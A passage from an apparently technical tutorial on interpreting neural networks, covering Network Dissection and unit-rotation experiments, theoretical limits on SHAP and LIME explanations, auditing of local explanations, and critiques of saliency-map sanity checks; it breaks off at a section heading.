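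Deeper networks also tended to have more unique detectors in their last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But these layers differ in their number of units, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure might favour large networks. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

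Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. The new network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the original's. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggest that either AlexNet could not separate more concepts or more concepts would not have helped it classify scenes.

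Zimmermann and colleagues later tested 767 units from nine networks and found that no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of them. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were slightly harder to interpret. These results don't support a general rule that bigger or newer networks are easier to interpret. They don't contradict the earlier counts, because the two studies measured different things. A network could have detectors for more concepts in its last layer even if its typical unit were no easier to understand.

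Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects. Zhou and colleagues explain that a scene contains many objects, so recognising beds and lamps may help a network classify the scene. A network trained to caption photographs also developed many object detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also dissected 12 *self-supervised* networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the order of video frames. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its inputs had no colour. These results cover only the self-supervised tasks of the time, nearly all tested with AlexNet or a close relative, so they do not show that networks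 need labels to develop units for objects.

The 2020 study found such units in a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained without labels to turn random numbers into realistic images of kitchens. Bau and colleagues compared each unit's activations with the objects in the images the network produced. Units in one middle layer matched 19 kinds of object and 41 parts. A unit for windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, although the network also generated some large windows without activating that unit.

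A unit's label can change as training continues, so anyone who retrains a network has to dissect it again. In AlexNet, object and part detectors started to appear after about 10,000 training steps, and two units that ended up detecting cars and aeroplanes had first detected roads. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and continued its training on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their labels. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, which have a similar colour and texture.

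Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how many units will match a concept. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to mix the units together, and they had already tested the effect of such mixing directly.

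### The rotation experiment

Network Dissection looks for concepts in single units, on the assumption that they are the right place to look. We could equally well examine a weighted sum of a layer's activations at one position. Each choice of weights is a *direction* in the space of activations, and a single unit is a direction that gives all the weight to one activation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that random directions are as easy to interpret as single units. If so, finding that a particular unit responds to dogs means little, because an arbitrary mixture of units might respond to something just as recognisable.

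Bau and colleagues tested this by *rotating* a layer, which replaces its units with the same number of mixtures without losing any information. Suppose unit a responds to snow and unit b to chairlifts. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

A = 0.71a + 0.71b

B = −0.71a + 0.71b

For a patch of snow, activations of 4 and 0 become 2.8 and −2.8, and for a chairlift, activations of 0 and 4 become 2.8 and 2.8. Mixture A responds equally to both, so neither label describes it well. But the next layer can still recover the original activations, because 0.71A − 0.71B gives a and 0.71A + 0.71B gives b.

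The researchers applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if concepts were equally common in all directions. When they rotated the layer gradually, the number fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

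This loss of recognisable units did not make the network worse at its task. A rotated network can in principle produce exactly the same outputs as the original if its next layer reverses the rotation. To check that training can find such a solution, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one.

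The 2013 study may have reached a different conclusion because it evaluated directions by the images that activated them most, and a few striking images can make a direction look more consistent than it is. In the rotated AlexNet, for example, one mixture looked like a good head detector when Zhou and colleagues examined its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

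The experiment shows that single units are a much better place to look for concepts than random mixtures, though a carefully chosen mixture might match a concept better than any single unit does. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) uses Network Dissection to label learned directions. In a ResNet18, 407 of 512 such directions passed the 0.04 threshold, covering 269 concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that learned directions in a language model were significantly easier to interpret than single neurons, which often responded in several unrelated contexts.

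### Why single units line up with concepts

If rotating a layer does not affect accuracy, it is not obvious why training should favour single units. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the effect to the activation function, the non-linear step that follows many layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative activations with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

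ReLU treats each unit separately, so the order in which we apply ReLU and a rotation matters. In the example above, the rotation came after ReLU, and the next layer could reverse it. If the rotation had come first, the patch of snow would have become 2.8 and −2.8, and ReLU would have changed the −2.8 to 0. Reversing the rotation would then give 2 and 2 instead of 4 and 0, so the patch would look like half snow and half chairlift.

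Godfrey and colleagues prove that we can change a layer without this problem only by reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number. An equivalent change after ReLU then undoes the one before it. ReLU therefore makes the directions of single units special, which they would not be in a purely linear network. Godfrey and colleagues also changed a layer just before ReLU in a small image network and retrained the layers after it. The network lost much less accuracy when they reordered and rescaled the units than when they applied a random rotation.

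They then repeated Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment on three larger networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as before. In a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so they had fewer to lose, but this does not explain the increase in ConvNeXt.

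These results limit the original finding to layers with a suitable activation function. Before labelling a layer's units in a newer network, a researcher should check whether the layer has one. Even then, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that an activation function encourages concepts to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

### Explaining a prediction with labelled units

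Labels for units can add detail to a class activation map. In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, CAM locates the evidence for a class by adding up the weighted activations of all the units at each position. We can instead keep the units separate, multiply each unit's total activation by its weight for the class, and use the labels to identify what the evidence is. Suppose Network Dissection has confirmed that the two units in the earlier heatmap respond to snow and chairlifts.

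| Unit | Total activation | Contribution to "ski resort" | Contribution to "glacier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Chairlift | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 |
| Class score | | 4 | 2 |

Snow and chairlifts contribute equally to "ski resort". For "glacier", snow counts in favour and chairlifts against. The heatmap showed these contributions as unlabelled hot and cold cells.

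Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to photographs of people doing everyday activities. They fitted a linear classifier to the pooled activations of a ResNet-152 trained on scenes. For each photograph, they ranked the units by weight times activation and highlighted the regions where the top units were most active. In a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "fishing", the top units had the labels "person", "tree", "river" and "water". The classifier mislabelled a photograph of "gardening" as "cutting vegetables", and one of the top units was a table detector that had responded to the ground. An ordinary heatmap might have highlighted the same ground, but it would not have suggested that the network had mistaken it for a table.

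The contributions are exact because they are the terms that the classifier adds up, but the labels are less certain. Network Dissection labels a unit using only the top 0.5% of its activations, while the unit's contribution to the score includes all of them. An activation of 2 at 100 positions contributes as much as an activation of 20 at ten positions, even if only the higher value is above the unit's threshold. The explanation could therefore attribute a large contribution to "table" when the unit was responding weakly to something else. Highlighting the unit's region helps the user notice this, as it did with the patch of ground.

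Some units also have no label, and a list of the top few units leaves out what the others contribute. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition*, a related method that *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes, shows how much of a class score is unexplained. It splits the class's weights into a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a remainder, and the class score splits in the same way. Suppose "snow" is the only concept available in the ski resort example, and its direction is the same as unit 1. The method would attribute 2 points of the score to snow and leave the other 2 in the remainder, so the user would know that half of the score was unexplained.

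## What has been proved about inferring a model from its explanations

At input 11 with baseline 00, SHAP gives both features 0.5 for AND, OR and AVERAGE. Setting x₁ to 0 gives an output of 0 for AND, 1 for OR and 0.5 for AVERAGE. A user who has only the explanation therefore can't predict the effect of removing a feature, even though the attributions are exact.

The Shapley formula for two features shows why. If f(10) is the output on input 10, and so on, the attribution of x₁ at input 11 is

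φ₁ = ½[f(10) − f(00)] + ½[f(11) − f(01)]

All three models have f(00) = 0 and f(11) = 1, so this simplifies to ½ + ½[f(10) − f(01)]. The explanation therefore depends only on the difference between f(10) and f(01). Setting both to 100 would still give 0.5 and 0.5.

Explaining a second input, 10, distinguishes the three models because their explanations differ there. Together, the explanations at 11 and 10 determine all four outputs of any model with two binary features. With more features, the number of explanations needed can grow very quickly.

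### Counting the unknowns

Twenty binary features have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and an unrestricted model can have a different output for each. A SHAP explanation contains 21 numbers, the base value and 20 attributions. Determining such a model would therefore take at least 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000, explanations.

Comparing how many numbers there are on each side works here because each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. An explanation therefore supplies at most 21 linear equations, and if there are fewer independent equations than unknown outputs, infinitely many models fit. Without this linearity, the comparison is not always sound, because a single number with enough digits can encode any amount of information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make a similar count for a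 single explanation. With d features, the marginal version of SHAP gives d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown averages, so 20 features give 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns.

The calculation can use far more information than its result contains. To explain the input with all 20 features on, against a baseline with all of them off, an exact calculation runs the model on every possible input, then condenses more than a million outputs into 21 numbers.

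The argument is much weaker for real models because they are restricted in form. A linear model with 20 features has only 21 parameters. One SHAP explanation is enough to recover them if the user knows each feature's average and no feature is exactly at its average. A model that also has a term for every pair of features has 211 parameters, so by the same count, recovering them takes at least 11 explanations rather than 50,000.

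However, the user has to know the model's structure, which the explanation doesn't reveal. Someone who knew that a toy model was linear could correctly infer AVERAGE from the attributions 0.5 and 0.5. If the model were actually AND, the same reasoning would predict 0.5 on input (1, 0), where the true output is 0.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues make this dependence on prior knowledge precise. Suppose a user knows that a model belongs to some class, such as decision trees, and sees its prediction for one input. Many models in the class would make the same prediction. The explanation rules out those that would have a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call it *informative* if the remaining models form a less complex set.

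Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, we draw some inputs at random, label each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. If the models consistent with an explanation can fit random labels as well as the full set could, then by this measure the explanation has not narrowed down the model's behaviour on other inputs.

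By this standard, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth if the test uses enough random inputs, but not for trees of unlimited depth. The proof uses the fact that an applicant's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that applicant. If income and savings are continuous, other applicants will almost never have exactly the same income or savings. A deep enough tree can put each of them in their own tiny box and give them any score without changing the first applicant's explanation.

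An explanation can be exactly right about one prediction and still be uninformative under this definition, because the definition concerns other inputs. In an additive model, where the output is a sum of one function per feature, SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature's function adds at the explained input, relative to that function's average. Günther and colleagues prove that this explanation is still uninformative if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. The definition is therefore a reasonable test for understanding a whole model, but not for judging whether a local explanation is correct.

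Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients, which they treat as a stand-in for LIME. A gradient and one output are enough to determine a linear model. But if the model also has a tiny, rapid ripple, the gradient may reflect only the ripple. Gradients become informative if we limit both how steep the model is and how fast its slope changes. LIME can average over a wider neighbourhood than a gradient does, so the negative results don't automatically apply to it at every kernel width.

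### The impossibility theorem

Users often want to know something much narrower than what the whole model does. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can't reliably answer even this kind of question without further assumptions about the model.

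The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. This is SHAP's local accuracy, with the average output as the base value. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages a feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients.

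Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test between two descriptions of how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. The user decides whether to reject the null hypothesis based on the attributions, and the decision may be partly random.

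Two numbers measure how good the user's rule is. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for any rule based on the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Always rejecting the null hypothesis also reaches it, with a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both methods ignore the model, yet no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

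The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. When the baseline is the training data, one suitable example is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions.

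### How the proof works

For example, suppose a model f scores applicants on income alone. An applicant's income is 5, the baseline is a single income of 10, and we want to know how the score changes between 4 and 6. By completeness, the attribution to income is f(5) − f(10).

| Model | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Score at 10 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
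| Falling near 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising near 5, lower at 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

Straight lines connect the scores in each row. The first three models behave differently around the applicant's income but have the same attribution. The first and last models are identical between 4 and 6 but have different attributions. Since the score at 10 can be anything, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution.

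For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues build a model that adds up one such function per feature. Linearity lets them set each attribution separately. They can therefore always find two models with the same attribution for the feature in question, one that fits the null hypothesis and one that fits the alternative. A rule that uses only this attribution cannot distinguish the two models.

These counterexamples are all additive models, with no interactions between features, for which SHAP measures each feature's contribution exactly. The attribution of 0 in the first row is correct for comparing an income of 5 with an income of 10, but the applicant wanted to compare 5 with 6. A defender of SHAP can therefore say that it correctly computes what it is defined to compute, and that the mistake is to use the result to answer a different question.

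Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues made this mistake, concluding from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measure of survival. The proof requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover criteria that are either on or off. But interactions between on/off features can also give features that matter a SHAP value of zero. For example, the model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is on, which LIME could not explain, gets SHAP values of 0 for both features at input 11 with baseline 00.

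### Is the worst case typical?

The guarantee fails if even one pair of models in the class is indistinguishable. Attributions could still be useful in practice if trained networks rarely resemble the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways.

The first example uses random models of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply. If n = 2, the input is x = 1, and the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75, then the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, as it is for about 31% of the models.

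Second, they tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone, and three were sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and reran the network.

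Bilodeau and colleagues used two tasks to compare SHAP and Integrated Gradients with LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The first task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. The second was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, as a step towards finding spurious features. They tried 40 thresholds for turning attributions into decisions.

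SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On the image data, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

These results fit the theorem, but the tests were harsh in some respects. The decision rule for the raise-or-lower task was to predict that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature had a large positive attribution. In the earlier lender example, income had a negative attribution because it was below average, but raising it would have raised the score. SHAP could therefore perform close to chance on this task even with linear models, although dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average would give the exact weight.

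This may also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No feature can be below its minimum, so in a linear model the attribution's sign is never wrong. The experiment is good evidence against reading the sign of an attribution as advice, as Bilodeau and colleagues note others had done, but weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information.

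The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, but the SHAP software hid groups of pixels at a time. LIME estimated a coefficient for every pixel from only 100 noisy copies of the image, and even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The usual version of LIME for images explains a few dozen super-pixels, so these tests provide little evidence about how well that version works.

### What the theorem leaves possible

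The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near one input determines their behaviour everywhere. It also does not apply to plain gradients for small enough changes, since a gradient is by definition the rate of change at the input. How small the changes must be depends on the model. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold.

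One response is to make the attributions more local, as Gajewski and colleagues do with VARSHAP. Its attributions add up to a change in variance, so the method is not complete and the theorem does not apply. This doesn't prove that VARSHAP succeeds where SHAP fails. VARSHAP also can't be used to answer the loan applicant's question, because its attributions don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

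A simpler option is to query the model directly. To learn how the score changes between incomes of 4 and 6, a user can run the model on several incomes in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries work for a well-defined question if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. SHAP can still fail under the same limit, because the counterexamples can satisfy it too.

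The paper's example has ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, and a model whose output can change no faster than its input. The user wants to know whether changing the features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. With one feature, fewer than a dozen queries are enough. In the paper's experiments on tabular data, a single SHAP explanation used 100 background examples and 500 groups of features, which can require as many as 50,000 runs of the model.

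The number of direct queries needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so querying is impractical for a whole photograph. The user also has to know which features to test. An attribution can still suggest some because it scores every feature at once, even if its score for any one of them is unreliable.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

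An explanation can be right about one model and wrong about another that is equally accurate. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the model returned x₁, so marginal SHAP gave x₁ all the credit. Another training run might produce a model that returns x₂ instead. That model would make the same predictions on all real inputs, but marginal SHAP would give x₂ all the credit.

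Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many inputs. They define three properties a ranking might have:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
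- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

According to the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated. The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the first ranks higher in one possible model and the second ranks higher in another. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

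The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. If two models disagree about the order of two features, no single order can match both. Caraker and colleagues report that they checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption holds for a particular training procedure.

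They also argue that the assumption is inevitable for standard randomised training. They say one step in that argument, that two correlated features almost never have exactly equal importance, is informal. They acknowledge that deterministic training that produces a single model is an exception. For example, ridge regression always gives two identical features the same weight, so they have equal importance.

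The preprint is dated May 2026, and its three authors describe themselves as independent researchers. Some of its other claims need more caution than the short proof. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model that adds many small trees together, the paper gives a formula to predict how many times as often the trees will use the favoured feature as another in its group. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the paper's own simulations found ratios between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

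Their survey is more useful as a practical warning. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of two correlated features 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between features that can stand in for each other. They report that this reduces reversals to below 1%. The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may not describe the model a lender uses. Someone who wants to understand that particular model can give up stability and keep a ranking that is faithful to it. Caraker and colleagues note that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model. Their theorem therefore limits what one model's ranking can establish about the data or other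 models, not what SHAP can reveal about the model it explains.

### Checking explanations from outside

The results so far assume that whoever provides the explanations is honest. But a company that uses a model to screen job applicants might prefer to publish explanations that make its decisions look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much data outsiders would need to check whether the company's explanations match its decisions.

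A local explanation can be described as a region around an input together with a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the model there. LIME, which uses a linear classifier, roughly fits this description. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, does too. It gives a rule such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", and the model's decision is supposed to be mostly the same wherever the rule holds.

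The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor chooses how much disagreement to tolerate and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss exceeds this limit. The auditor has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, but can't choose new inputs to test.

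How much data the auditor needs depends on the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the *locality* λ of a set of explanations as the smallest share of the data that falls in any one region. They prove that the auditor can need a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. With substantially fewer cases, every auditing procedure has some combination of model and explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so the two results nearly match for small regions.

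The reason is that the auditor can check an explanation only against cases in its region. If a region contains 1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. If it contains one applicant in a billion, the sample will almost certainly include nobody from the region except the applicant whose decision the company explained. The company could then claim almost anything about the region without contradicting the data.

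Making the regions larger would help the auditor, but the simple classifier might then no longer match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation within a ball around that point must either disagree with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, 3^(1−d) is less than one case in a billion.

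This example is artificial, and the lower bound is a worst case. An explanation method can sometimes avoid the problem by looking for large regions, as Anchors does. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors' explanations can be both useful and checkable for tabular data with few features. They expect the regions to be extremely small for photographs, where a linear approximation that works for slightly altered versions of one picture is unlikely to work for other natural pictures.

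Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's results do not cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation specifies neither a region nor a classifier to compare with the model. They leave extending their framework to such methods for future work. An outsider who has only a model's decisions and SHAP attributions still has no direct way to test whether the attributions are genuine.

An explanation could pass the audit and still mislead people about why the model makes its decisions. For example, its classifier could match the model's decisions throughout a region by using a feature that is correlated with the one the model uses.

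An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs faces a much smaller obstacle, because they can test as many cases within a region as they like. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend giving a trusted third party more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data, which companies may be unwilling to share with the public.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could also publish more information with each explanation. For a model with a known limit on its steepness, a gradient explanation becomes informative if the developer guarantees that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. But if almost no other real cases fall within that distance, outsiders who can't query the model would have little data to check the guarantee.

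## Tests on models whose workings are known

It is hard to measure how often explanations are wrong in practice, because nobody has a list of the features a deep network uses. Researchers therefore build or alter a model so that they know at least part of what it relies on, then check whether explanations of its predictions agree with what they know.

### LIME's test on small models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words from any one review as features. They could therefore see which words each classifier used. LIME then listed up to ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each dataset, and the researchers measured *recall*, the share of the words the classifier used that appeared in LIME's list.

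LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both datasets. A comparison method that removes words one at a time until the prediction changes did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output. LIME's altered copies usually lack several words at once, which makes it easier to detect words that affect the output only in combination.

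Recall is a lenient measure because it ignores the size and sign of the coefficients. A list that contains x₁ and x₂ has perfect recall whether the model computes AND, OR or AVERAGE.

There are also good reasons not to extend the result to deep networks. The classifiers used the same words that LIME switches on and off, so LIME could represent every feature that mattered. It couldn't do so for an image network that responds to a sepia tint. LIME's list was also as long as the longest possible answer, whereas an image network may combine thousands of pixels. Finally, logistic regression is linear until it converts its score to a probability in the last step, so a linear surrogate suits it unusually well.

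Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers with no such answer key, including a random forest of 1,000 trees whose inputs were averaged word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy and removed them from each review. If the classifier's prediction changed, they counted it as untrustworthy. A simulated user removed only the marked features that appeared in LIME's explanation, and distrusted the classifier's prediction if the surrogate's prediction changed. For every classifier, the user's verdicts were more accurate with LIME than with the three other methods. This is better evidence about complex models than the recall test, but it still concerns one review at a time, and the simulated user knew in advance which features to distrust.

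### Randomising what a network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a less demanding test that can be applied to any network. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For Inception v3, this took 17 stages, and the heatmap at each stage was compared with the original. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmap for this network as for a properly trained one, the heatmap can't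 explain how the images relate to their labels.

| Method | How it makes a heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score with each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Activation maps weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Failed |
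| Gradient × input, and Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixels' values, or by their difference from a baseline | Mixed |

The experiments did not include LIME or SHAP. Grad-CAM passed, but this result depends on how we compare the heatmaps. One of the measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. Grad-CAM's SSIM scores for Inception v3 stayed near 1, close to those of the two methods that failed.

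The results are mixed because multiplying gradients by pixel brightness can preserve the shape of the image if the heatmap ignores signs. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 9 and 8, and a network with random weights has the gradients 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. Multiplying them gives 0, 0, 3.6 and −1.6. Another random network might have the gradients −0.6, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0, 0, −4.5 and 2.4. The signs are reversed, but a heatmap that shows only the sizes would highlight the same two pixels. Similarly, a white digit on a black background would keep its shape in the heatmap, whatever the network has learned. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original Inception v3 heatmap fell to zero almost at once, but it did not when they dropped them.

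They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some heatmaps looked very similar to that output. A heatmap that outlines a bird may therefore get its outline from the photograph rather than from the network.

### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the weight test because of the images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a sound method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one.

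Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both heatmaps looked different from an untrained network's. Guided Backprop also did well on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Most of the evidence is example heatmaps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. The plain gradient also passed these tests, so they are no reason to prefer either method.

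Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that noise gets an excellent score. When SSIM compares two heatmaps A and B, it multiplies several terms, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two similar patches with a covariance of 0.8 score 1.61/2.01 = 0.80, while two patches of unrelated noise, with a covariance of 0, score 0.01/2.01 = 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore appear highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in ReLU networks tend to be noisy, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well.

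The second problem is that randomising the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a correct heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has connections that carry activations past each block of layers unchanged. The class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so the network's behaviour had changed only partly. A faithful heatmap should also have changed only partly.

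They then ranked the methods with a different test, blurring the regions each heatmap ranked highest and measuring the effect on the prediction. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomisation test. The blurring test also has a weakness, because it gives the network unusual images, but the reversal is a good reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone.

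Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Their results show that passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and that failing it may have other causes. Researchers still use the test to support stronger claims. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image transformer, and concludes from the low similarity after randomisation that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although random dots would also have had low similarity.

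### A planted background

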